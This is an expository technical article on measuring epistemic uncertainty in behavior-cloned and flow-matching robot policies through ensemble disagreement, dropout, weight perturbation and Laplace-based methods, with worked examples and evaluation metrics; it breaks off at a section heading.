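# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of what a behavior-cloned robot policy does not know

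## Behavior-cloned policies and the uncertainty that disagreement is meant to measure

Behavior cloning trains a robot controller by supervised learning. A person performs a task many times, usually by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations. The trained network, called a policy, maps sensor readings to motor commands. It produces a command for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the demonstrations, and the command does not indicate how well the data support it. Ensemble disagreement is one attempt to estimate that support. Engineers train several policies on the same demonstrations, feed them the same observation and measure how far their outputs differ. The outputs should lie close together where the demonstrations determine what to do, and should scatter where they do not, because the training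 runs generalize differently there.

### Learning actions from images

Most of these policies are visuomotor, meaning they map camera images, and usually the robot's joint positions, to actions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case. An operator moves a small pair of "leader" arms, a larger pair copies the motion, and the system records four camera streams and the joint positions 50 times a second. The network learns to predict the leader arms' positions from the images and the state of the larger arms. About ten minutes of demonstrations were enough for 80 to 90 percent success on tasks such as slotting a battery into a device.

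Supervised learning usually assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. A robot policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect what it observes next. If a gripper stops a few millimeters short of a cup, for example, the next image shows a gap that few demonstrations contain. The next action is then likely to be slightly worse, and the error can grow with each step. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such deviations carry the robot into states that the expert rarely or never visited.

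Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states that the expert visits. If errors had no effect on later states, the policy would make an average of $T\epsilon$ errors over $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a result under which the expected number can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$. An error can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later step also goes wrong, because no demonstration shows how to recover. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two formulas give 0.1 and 10. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far, which works but takes up the expert's time.

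Continuous motor commands can make matters worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, on some imitation problems, every smooth, deterministic policy has an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's data. This holds even in stable systems, where the effect of any single disturbance dies away. The result is a worst case, and some methods can avoid it. On the paper's own hard example, a policy that generates its actions from noise did better than plain regression, and one that committed to several actions at a time did better still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that committing to action sequences is enough to avoid the problem when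 the robot's dynamics are stable without feedback from the policy. When they are not, adding noise while the expert demonstrates can avoid it. In either case, a low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence of how the policy will perform on the robot. Outside changes, such as a new object or a bumped camera, add to the mismatch between the situations a policy meets and those in its training data, which is called distribution shift.

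These sequences are action chunks, short runs of future actions that a policy predicts at once. Zhao and colleagues point out that chunks of $k$ actions shorten the effective horizon by a factor of $k$, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. Chunks also limit how often a warning can arrive. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) execute chunks of 8 or 10 actions in full before the policy processes another image, so they get a new uncertainty score only once per chunk.

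Policies also differ in how they produce a chunk. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) distinguishes regression, which maps an observation to one fixed action, from generative policies, which represent a distribution of actions. Generative policies are used because people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error goes straight into the obstacle. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) avoids this by refining random noise into an action sequence, so different noise can lead to different valid actions.

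Flow matching does something similar with a learned velocity field $v$. Generation starts from a chunk $x$ of pure Gaussian noise at $s=0$ and repeatedly applies

$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta\, v(x_s, s, o),$$

where $o$ is the observation, until $s=1$. Ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$ are common. The field gives a disagreement score a second thing to compare, besides the finished actions.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a large pretrained network and takes a written instruction along with the images. *π0* (2024), for example, attaches an "action expert" to a language-model backbone and generates action chunks by flow matching. Training a second copy of such a model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for substitutes for an ensemble that perturb the weights of one policy or score its inputs directly.

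### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces both. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. For example, Lee and Har fine-tuned a policy on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup into a box, then tested it with a black cup. A few demonstrations with black cups should mostly remove any doubt the new color raises about the correct motion.

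Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data would not remove. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a robot arm stacks three blocks in any of six equally acceptable arrangements. A thousand more demonstrations would still show six arrangements. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever its possible actions varied widely would therefore stop it when it was choosing the first block, even though nothing was wrong.

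For a single number, such as how far the gripper moves sideways, the law of total variance separates the two. Let $M$ ensemble members each predict a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Then

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

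Suppose an ensemble has three members with means 1, 2 and 3, each with variance 0.5, so the average variance is also 0.5. The means lie 1, 0 and 1 away from their average of 2, so their variance is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$, and the total is about 1.17. If new demonstrations pulled all three means to 2, the variance of the means would fall to 0, leaving a total of 0.5.

The arithmetic is exact, but the labels on its terms assume that the ensemble members represent all the weight settings that the data leave plausible, each counted according to its probability. This holds in the Bayesian version that Lee and Har start from, but two or three training runs give only a crude sample of those settings. If the resulting members all make the same mistake, their means coincide and the epistemic term is close to zero, however little information the data contain about the situation.

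The variance of the members' means can also miss a real difference. If one member goes left or right of an obstacle with equal probability, at $-1$ or $+1$, and another always goes straight, at 0, both means are 0. The epistemic term is then 0, even though the second member hits the obstacle. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use a version based on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. They subtract the average entropy of each member's predictions from the entropy of the pooled predictions. In the obstacle example, the pooled entropy is 1.5 bits and the average is 0.5, so the disagreement is 1 bit. This definition is safer for generative policies but harder to compute.

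### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong actions, failed rollouts

Three questions about a robot in operation are easily confused: whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the policy's action is wrong, and whether the rollout will fail. A rollout is one execution from a starting situation to success, failure or timeout. Epistemic uncertainty is most closely related to whether the input is unfamiliar, since it concerns what the data support. The person responsible for the robot mostly wants to know whether the rollout will fail.

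An input can be unfamiliar to a policy without making it fail. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, added mild noise to a simulated robot's camera images. A novelty score on the wrist camera ranked a noisy starting image above a clean one about 82 percent of the time, yet the experiment showed no loss of success. Blacking out the wrist image instead reduced success to zero.

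Failures also occur in unchanged scenes. Römer and colleagues (2025) sort rollouts by outcome and by whether the experimenters had changed the scene, and they treat the contrast between successes in changed scenes and failures in unchanged ones as the informative test. A detector that responds only to novelty would tend to rate those successes as riskier than those failures. A wrong action also does not always make a rollout fail, since a robot that misses a grasp may get another try.

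Outcomes also depend on chance. Keller and colleagues ran their policies three times from each starting situation. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, about 44 percent of the variance in outcomes was between repeats of the same start. A score computed from the first image alone cannot account for that part, but a score that the robot updates during execution might.

### How studies grade an uncertainty score

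AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Because scores change from step to step, researchers must first reduce each rollout to one number, and Lee and Har use the maximum. AUROC does not require an alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show how well any of them would perform with a fixed threshold.

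Balanced accuracy does require an alarm level. It is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged. Plain accuracy would mislead here. In one of Lee and Har's test suites, the policy succeeded in 97.8 percent of rollouts, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 97.8 percent but a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

Detection time is the step of the first alarm as a share of the rollout's length, averaged over the failures that the detector caught. Lower is better, but a detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout gets a perfect score, so detection time means little without balanced accuracy. The 2025 paper by Römer and colleagues combines the two in timestep-wise accuracy, where a failure caught 30 percent of the way through a rollout counts as 0.7 of a detection.

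Rank correlation, by contrast, is used to compare tasks. Römer and colleagues (2026) average a policy's uncertainty over the starting situations of each task and check whether the order of the tasks by uncertainty matches their order by success rate. Spearman's coefficient is $-1$ when tasks with higher uncertainty always have lower success rates. Their paper and the one by Keller and colleagues report it with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Both papers call this calibration, though the term usually implies more. A correlation of 0.7 describes only how well the orderings match and does not turn an uncertainty score into a probability of failure.

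Failed rollouts are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect, so most detectors set the alarm level with a conformal threshold, which needs only successful ones. Lee and Har run the policy until it has succeeded $N$ times under familiar conditions, record the highest score in each success, and sort these values. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 50 successes and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 49th value. If a new success is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 51 are equally likely, it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or about 4 percent. At the same $\alpha$, the rule needs at least 19 successes, because with fewer the required position is greater than $N$.

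The guarantee bounds only the rate of false alarms on successful rollouts under the conditions of calibration, averaged over possible calibration sets. It does not bound how many failures the detector misses, so a threshold that no rollout ever reached would satisfy it. It also does not hold under distribution shift, when a warning matters most. For example, a new background can raise the scores of good rollouts. Lee and Har state this limit and measure performance under shift empirically. In the 2025 study by Römer and colleagues, the threshold with the best timestep-wise accuracy varied over the rollout, and their guarantee does not apply to it. This threshold caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successes.

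Most of these measurements come from a few simulated benchmarks:

- LIBERO tests whether a policy can carry out written instructions in household manipulation tasks; its suite of ten long tasks goes by both LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-10.
- LIBERO-PRO tests the same skills after a change in object positions, surroundings or the look of objects.
- LIBERO-Plus tests robustness along seven kinds of perturbation, among them object layout and camera viewpoint.
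- robomimic tests how well policies learn a handful of robot-arm tasks, such as lifting a cube or hanging up a tool, from fixed sets of demonstrations.

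## How ensembles, dropout and weight perturbation produce disagreement

A disagreement score requires at least two sets of weights that fit the demonstrations about equally well. Deep ensembles produce them by training the network several times, while Monte Carlo dropout, weight perturbation and the Laplace approximation derive them from one trained network. The score also depends on which outputs are compared. For policies that generate actions from noise, a poor choice of outputs can completely hide the effect of the weights.

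### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture, each trained in the ordinary way but with its own random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order in which the network sees the demonstrations, so the runs end at different weights. Where the demonstrations don't determine the action, a member's output depends on its seed.

Engineers can add variation by resampling the data. If each member trains on 50 demonstrations drawn with replacement from a set of 50, its training data includes about 32 distinct ones, and the members' differences then also reflect how much the policy depends on particular demonstrations. But every member learns from less data than was available, which is a serious drawback when a person had to steer the robot through each demonstration.

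Ensembles of large pretrained policies have less room for variation, because researchers avoid repeating the pretraining for each member. In their 2026 paper on flow-based policies, Römer and colleagues fine-tune one base checkpoint $M$ times on the same demonstrations, reshuffled for each run. Most of their experiments use $M=2$. In the LIBERO experiments, each member trains for 30,000 steps on 1,437 demonstrations, and both members train on any new demonstrations that arrive. Because the members share their starting weights, an error in the checkpoint can survive in both.

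At each decision, every member processes the same observation. If the members are regression policies, the usual score is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the numbers in the action chunk. Two members give a noisy estimate. If their predictions for one coordinate were independent draws from the same Gaussian, the squared difference between them would have a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over a chunk of several hundred numbers reduces this noise, but by less than it would if the numbers were independent, because a member whose prediction is too far left in one action is usually too far left in the next.

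The comparison does not use the demonstrations, so Keller and colleagues describe ensemble disagreement as an indirect signal of demonstration coverage. Training runs can produce policies that disagree where data are sparse, but they do not necessarily do so.

### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The network processes the same observation many times, each time with a different random subset switched off, and the spread of the outputs is the disagreement score. Each subset serves as an ensemble member, so one training run supplies as many members as the robot has time to sample.

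Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, built an early robot policy of this kind. An image network feeds a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, and one or two dropout layers follow. They trained the policy on 4,000 simulated demonstrations per task. At every step the policy draws 50 actions and the robot executes their mean. Drawing more than about 50 did not make the mean more accurate. The disagreement score is the sum of the samples' variances along each axis (the trace of their covariance matrix). When the score stays high, the robot backs up to a recent position where the score was lower and tries again.

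Like other action-based scores, the raw trace is flawed because it is small whenever the motions are small. Suppose two samples near an object move 0.1 cm left and 0.1 cm right. Their variance is 0.01 square centimeters. Two samples in free space that both move forward, by 2.0 and 2.4 cm, have a variance of 0.04, so the trace indicates more uncertainty in the second case even though only the first involves doubt about direction. Hung and colleagues therefore split each motion into its length, weighted by $\lambda$, and its direction as a unit vector, weighted by $1-\lambda$, before they compute the trace. With lengths in centimeters and $\lambda=0.5$, the first case scores 0.25 and the second 0.01.

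How often units drop out also matters. Let one unit contribute $c$ to an output. Dropout removes the contribution with probability $p$ and otherwise scales it up to $c/(1-p)$, so that its average stays at $c$. The variance is then

$$c^2\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or $0.11c^2$ for $p=0.1$ and $c^2$ for $p=0.5$. The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula. If an engineer fixes $p$ by hand, more data can lower the score only by changing the weights, and the overall level of uncertainty is largely the engineer's choice.

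Hung and colleagues let training choose the rate, using a variant called concrete dropout. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so concrete dropout replaces it with a smooth one,

$$\tilde z=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the unit's output is multiplied by $1-\tilde z$. For a small temperature $\tau$, $\tilde z$ is close to 1 with probability $p$ and close to 0 otherwise, but gradient descent can now adjust $p$ together with the weights. Fitting the demonstrations favors a low rate. A penalty term in the loss favors rates nearer one half, and its influence shrinks as the data set grows.

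Even with a learned rate, the meaning of the score is less clear than for an ensemble. Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026) remark in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that dropout tends to blur the separation between epistemic and aleatoric effects. Lee and Har also point out that Monte Carlo dropout does not apply directly to pretrained vision-language-action models that were trained without dropout. Such a network has not learned to work with missing units, so switching some off would mostly measure how much this disrupts its output, and the disruption could be as severe on a familiar observation as on a strange one.

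### Comparing policies that can choose between actions

Unlike regression policies, generative policies can return different action chunks for the same observation, so two ensemble members may differ only because they drew different noise. Suppose two identical policies each pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right with equal probability. If they draw their noise independently, they choose the same side half the time and end up 20 cm apart the other half. Noise alone therefore produces an expected squared distance of $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 20^2=200$ square centimeters.

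For independent draws $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-b)^2\right]=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2.$$

The two variances are aleatoric and equal 100 each in the example. If a second scene has only one valid motion and the members' actions lie 5 cm apart, the squared distance is 25. Independent sampling therefore gives the harmless choice of side an uncertainty score eight times that of a real disagreement. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of 200 more precise but does not reduce the bias. Römer and colleagues include a score of this type, Action-L2, among their baselines. It averages the plain distance between every pair of chunks from two members, and in the obstacle example it would converge to 10 cm.

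The simplest remedy is to give both members the same starting noise. Two identical flow-matching policies then follow identical paths, and the distance is zero. Gupta and colleagues similarly define epistemic covariance for diffusion models by how the output varies as the weights change, with every other source of randomness held fixed. GU, a baseline in the experiments by Römer and colleagues, also works this way. It takes the variance across members for each number in the chunk, adds $10^{-8}$, takes the logarithm and sums the results. Because of the logarithm, doubling the variance of one coordinate adds about 0.69 to the score whether the members differ there by a millimeter or by a decimeter.

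Shared noise does not remove the problem entirely. A boundary in the space of starting noise separates the samples that lead to a left chunk from those that lead to a right chunk, and two trained members will place it slightly differently. If one goes right in 50 percent of cases and the other in 54 percent, then 4 percent of the noise samples send them to opposite sides, and the expected squared distance is $0.04\times 400=16$ square centimeters. A single sample gives either 0 or 400, so an unlucky draw produces the largest possible score even though the members agree almost perfectly about what to do. This happens because the two paths can diverge before their endpoints are compared.

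### Velocity-field disagreement

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which Römer and colleagues introduced, compares the members during generation instead. One member generates an action chunk, and at each intermediate state the score compares its velocity with the velocity that another member's field gives at the same point. Because both fields are evaluated at the same point, it does not matter which side the chunk is heading for.

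The score is not an arbitrary choice of distance. Its derivation starts from the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty, pooled entropy minus average entropy. This quantity is the mutual information between the action and the weights, meaning how much the action would reveal about which member produced it. An equivalent form uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log p(x)-\log q(x)\right],$$

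which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ assigns less probability to what $p$ produces. The mutual information is the average divergence of each member's distribution $p_i$ from the pooled distribution $\bar p$. Because the divergence is convex in its second argument, the divergence from an average is at most the average of the divergences, which gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}D(p_i\,\|\,p_j).$$

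The right side can be computed from pairs of members, without the pooled distribution, but it can be much larger than the left. Mutual information cannot exceed $\log M$, which is 1 bit for two members. Two members whose actions never coincide reach that maximum, while the divergence between them is infinite. This looseness is useful for a monitor because the bound can still separate large disagreements from very large ones after the mutual information has stopped rising.

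The next step turns a divergence between action distributions, which is expensive to compute for chunks with hundreds of numbers, into a comparison of velocities. Both members start from the same Gaussian noise, so at $s=0$ their divergence is zero. As $s$ increases, the velocity fields $u_1$ and $u_2$ move probability to different places, and the divergence changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{ds}D(p_{1,s}\,\|\,p_{2,s})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{1,s}}\left[(u_1-u_2)^\top\left(\nabla\log p_{1,s}-\nabla\log p_{2,s}\right)\right].$$

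Here $\nabla\log p$ is the direction in which the log density rises fastest. Flow matching usually trains on straight lines from noise to data, and for those paths the density and the velocity determine each other:

$$\nabla\log p_s(x)=\frac{s\,u_s(x)-x}{1-s}.$$

Subtracting this expression for the two members cancels $x$ and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(u_1-u_2)$. Substituting that into the rate and adding up from $s=0$ to $s=1$ gives the identity that Römer and colleagues prove:

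$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{1,s}}\left[\left\|u_1(x,s)-u_2(x,s)\right\|^2\right]ds.$$

Two one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means that differ by $m$ provide a check on the integral, because their divergence is known to be $m^2/2$. The velocity difference is $m(1-s)/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$ at every $x$, and the integral also comes to $m^2/2$.

In practice, the policy has $N$ solver steps at $s_\ell=\ell/N$ and learned fields $v_1$ and $v_2$. For two members, the score for an observation $o$ is

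$$\text{VFD}(o)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v_1(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},s_\ell,o)-v_2(x^{(i)}_{s_\ell},s_\ell,o)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is a chunk that member $i$ is generating. A small batch of noise samples approximates the expectation. Half of the comparisons follow member 1's path and half follow member 2's. The score averages over distinct pairs only, which for two members makes it twice the bound above and leaves every ranking the same.

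Suppose the two velocities differ by a vector of constant length $d$ throughout a ten-step generation. The weights at $s=0,0.1,\dots,0.9$ are 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9. They sum to 19.29, so averaging over the ten steps gives a score of about $1.93d^2$, with 47 percent coming from the last step. Late steps count more because the chunk is nearly a finished action by then. Early on, it is mostly noise, and later steps can still remove a velocity error.

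In this example, the sum for $N$ steps is $\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, which grows without bound as $N$ increases. It is 1.93 for ten steps, 2.60 for twenty and 4.19 for a hundred. With exact velocity fields and a finite divergence, the difference between the members would have to shrink toward the end, as it does for the two Gaussians, where ten steps already give $0.498m^2$. The difference between two trained networks need not shrink this way near $s=1$. The score remains finite because the solver never evaluates the last point, but an alarm threshold set with ten steps may not be right for twenty.

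Römer and colleagues tested the estimator on a small problem with a known answer. They trained five flow-matching models on 4,000 examples whose inputs lay in a ring and whose outputs followed a mixture of two Gaussians. VFD was low on the ring and rose away from it, much like the models' actual divergence from the true distribution. This shows that the formula works when the ensemble is varied enough. But the inputs and outputs had only two dimensions each, so the test doesn't show whether two fine-tuned copies of a large policy are varied enough.

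Monitoring a moving robot uses a shorter version of the score. This version follows only the path of the acting policy, whose velocities the robot computes anyway, and compares the members' velocities at a few values of $s$. With the single value $s=0.8$, the weight is 4 and the remaining interval is 0.2 long, so the score is 0.8 times the squared velocity difference.

### Perturbing the weights of one policy

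If a second training run is too much trouble, random changes to the weights of the existing policy can stand in for it. Lee and Har do this with low-rank perturbations. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, variant $k$ uses

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,A^{(k)}\left(B^{(k)}\right)^{\top},$$

where $A^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows, $B^{(k)}$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ rows, and both have $r$ columns of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The factor $\sigma$ sets the strength. For a matrix with 16,384 inputs and 2,048 outputs, changing every entry independently would take 33.6 million random numbers per variant. With Lee and Har's rank of $r=64$, the two factors contain 1.2 million.

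The procedure needs no training. Before each episode, the program draws four pairs of factors and keeps them fixed until the episode ends, so that each variant remains the same policy throughout. At each decision, the original policy and its four variants process the same observation with the same starting noise. The program computes the variance of each predicted number across the five action chunks, averages these variances over all time steps and action dimensions, and smooths the result over the last five decisions. The robot executes only the original policy's actions.

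In the flow-matching policy π0.5, Lee and Har perturb one matrix in every transformer layer of the vision-language backbone except the first, and leave the action-generating part unchanged. In OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts actions by regression, they perturb the vision encoder. The variants therefore differ in how they represent the scene. If all five variants produce the same action for a familiar image, the disagreement score is low.

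Their strength for π0.5 is $\sigma=0.6$. The formula implies that the perturbation shifts each output of the matrix by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt r$ times the root-mean-square size of the inputs, or 4.8 times for these settings. This shift does not depend on the size of the trained weights, so $\sigma$ is not a percentage of them, and a layer with small weights changes proportionally more. Römer and colleagues, who tried weight perturbation as a substitute for their second member, instead add independent Gaussian noise to the entries of each weight tensor in proportion to the standard deviation of that tensor's values. For the backbone, a proportion of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best, and at 0.5 the score detected failures worse than chance.

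The perturbation strength $\sigma$ has to be chosen carefully. When $\sigma$ is very small, the variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so changing $\sigma$ rescales all scores without changing their order. When $\sigma$ is large, the variants are no longer competent policies and disagree on every input. Switching on dropout in a network trained without it raises a similar objection, because the perturbed networks were never trained either. Perturbation has the advantage of adjustable strength, but someone still has to find a good value for each policy.

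A more basic objection is that random perturbations don't reflect how precisely the demonstrations determine each weight. Weights that are determined less precisely should vary more, but Lee and Har's formula changes all of them alike. The score therefore measures how sensitive the action is to the weights at a given observation. That sensitivity may well be greater in unfamiliar scenes, because training has not reduced it there, but this is an assumption about trained networks and does not follow from the formula.

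### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation uses the data to shape the perturbation. It models the plausible weights as a Gaussian centered on the trained ones, with a covariance derived from the curvature of the training loss. A weight gets a small variance if changing it raises the loss steeply, because the data then determine it well, and a large variance if the loss barely changes.

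For a whole network the curvature matrix has as many rows as there are weights, which is far too many. The common shortcut treats only the final layer as uncertain. In many flow-matching policies this layer is linear: it multiplies a vector of features $\phi$, which the earlier layers compute, by a weight matrix to get the velocity. The variance of a predicted velocity coordinate is then, up to a scale factor,

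$$\gamma^2=\phi^\top\left(\sum_{n}\phi_n\phi_n^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi,$$

where the $\phi_n$ are the features of the training examples and $\lambda$ reflects how strongly the prior holds weights near zero. Take two features, $\lambda=1$ and 50 training examples that all have $\phi=(1,0)$. The matrix in the middle is diagonal with entries 51 and 1. A new input with features $(1,0)$ gets a variance of $1/51\approx 0.02$, and one with features $(0,1)$ gets 1. An undirected perturbation of the same layer would give both inputs the same variance.

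The weakness is that the variance depends on the image only through its features. If the robot sees an object it has never seen before, and the earlier layers happen to map the image to $(1,0)$, the variance is again 0.02. A network trained to output velocities may learn to discard whatever does not affect them, including the details that would mark a scene as new.

Two experiments suggest that this is a real handicap. Gupta and colleagues used training data that form nine clusters on a grid, and found that a last-layer approximation gave low uncertainty to generated points that landed between clusters, where there are no data. Their own method, FLARE, which computes the curvature for a random subset of weights from all layers, gave the same points high uncertainty. In robot policies, Römer and colleagues drew a second SmolVLA model from a last-layer approximation and computed VFD between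 it and the original. Over five rounds of fine-tuning, this VFD tracked success rates much less well than VFD between two trained members. Some of the gap may come from their simplified curvature matrix, which ignores interactions between weights.

In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the last layer but widen its input. They append the policy's own image, language and joint-position embeddings to $\phi$ and give the new entries output weights of zero, so the actions do not change. The Laplace approximation still assigns those weights a variance, so the score can respond to anything the embeddings retain. To test this, they gave π0.5 ten tabletop tasks with specific, ordinary and vague instructions, keeping the first image the same. As the wording became vaguer, seven scores stayed nearly flat with the original features, but six of them rose with the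 wider input. The seventh, DECU, compares velocities very late in the generation and cannot exceed $\log M$, which it had already reached.

### Why BayesDiff's variance vanishes, and how CoMP restores it

After fitting a Laplace approximation, the program can draw several sets of last-layer weights and treat them like an ensemble. With 16 draws, though, the estimated variance of a single Gaussian coordinate is typically off by about 37 percent. BayesDiff, a method designed for diffusion models, tracks a mean and a variance for the action chunk and updates both at every solver step, so it doesn't need to draw whole policies. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove that for flow matching these updates lose nearly all of the uncertainty when the solver takes many small steps.

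To see why, suppose a wrong set of weights adds a constant error $e$ to the velocity, where $e$ has variance $v$ across plausible weights. The solver takes $T$ steps of length $1/T$. One set of weights generates the whole chunk, so the errors add up to $T\times e/T=e$, and the finished chunk has variance $v$. BayesDiff instead averages over the weights anew at each step, as if the policy had picked fresh weights every time. The errors are then independent and partly cancel. Each contributes a variance of $v/T^2$, so the total is $v/T$, which is a tenth of $v$ with ten steps.

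The proof for real velocity fields also accounts for the flow stretching existing errors. If the velocities at any two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states, one step can multiply the variance by at most $(1+L/T)^2$. All $T$ steps together can multiply it by at most $e^{2L}$ (with $e$ now the base of natural logarithms), however large $T$ is. The total variance is therefore at most $e^{2L}\,\bar\sigma^2/T$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the largest velocity variance, and this bound still goes to zero as the steps get smaller. In a two-dimensional example with 100 steps, BayesDiff returned 1/46 of the correct variance. An engineer who adds solver steps to get more accurate actions would therefore see the estimated uncertainty fall without learning anything new about the policy.

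Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) repairs this by also tracking how the state of the chunk depends on the weights. Let $P_i$ be the covariance of the chunk at step $i$, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the weights, and $C_i$ the covariance between the two. Near the average path, a deviation in the state carries over to the next step through a matrix $A_i$, and a deviation in the weights enters through a matrix $B_i$, which is proportional to the step length. The updates are

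$$C_{i+1}=A_iC_i+B_i\Sigma,$$
$$P_{i+1}=A_iP_iA_i^\top+A_iC_iB_i^\top+B_iC_i^\top A_i^\top+B_i\Sigma B_i^\top.$$

A two-step example with scalars shows the effect. Let $A=1$, $B=0.5$ and $\Sigma=1$, starting from $P=C=0$. After the first step, $C=0.5$ and $P=0.25$. After the second, $P=0.25+0.25+0.25+0.25=1$, which is correct for a constant error with variance 1. Without the two middle terms, $P$ would be 0.5. One version of CoMP, named after the extended Kalman filter, computes $A_i$ from derivatives of the network. The other, named after the unscented Kalman filter, passes a set of nearby states through the solver step and measures their spread. This second version handles strongly curved velocity fields better.

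Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues checked the calibration of both methods on three robomimic tasks, with a separate policy for each task and 50 solver steps. For each of 150 observations per task, they drew 6,000 sets of last-layer weights, generated a chunk from each set with the same starting noise, and used the variance of the chunks as the reference. BayesDiff's estimate was 6 to 23 percent of the reference variance, depending on the task, while both versions of CoMP came within 0.2 percent of it.

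A score that was only too small by a constant factor would do no harm, since a monitor sets its threshold on the same scale, but the missing terms also corrupt the ranking of observations. Of the observations that the reference ranked as most or least uncertain, BayesDiff placed at most 40 percent in the right group, and its ordering changed with the number of solver steps. CoMP placed 77 to 93 percent correctly, and its ordering was stable from 50 to 400 steps.

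The reference in this test is the last-layer approximation itself, so the agreement within 0.2 percent shows only that CoMP carries a given uncertainty through the solver almost without loss. It doesn't show that the last layer contains the right uncertainty. A method that covers all layers can still lose variance in the solver. FLARE also adds each step's contribution as a separate variance, so the argument about independent errors should apply to it too.

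Correlation between errors at successive steps should matter even when no weights vary. *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) trains one network to output a velocity and an estimate of its own error at that point, then propagates the error with a recursion modeled on BayesDiff. The resulting variance helped to pick out poor samples on images. But the recursion treats the error as independent noise at each step. The error is a lasting difference between the learned velocity and the true one, so it is likely to point the same way for several steps in a row.

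## Scores that need only one network

With a single trained policy whose weights are fixed, engineers can measure how widely its sampled actions scatter, how directly it turns noise into an action, how much its plan changes between decisions, and how far an observation lies from familiar ones. None of these measurements compares different weights that fit the same demonstrations, so each can indicate the policy's epistemic uncertainty only under an assumption, and the assumptions fail in different situations.

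### Spread among a policy's own samples

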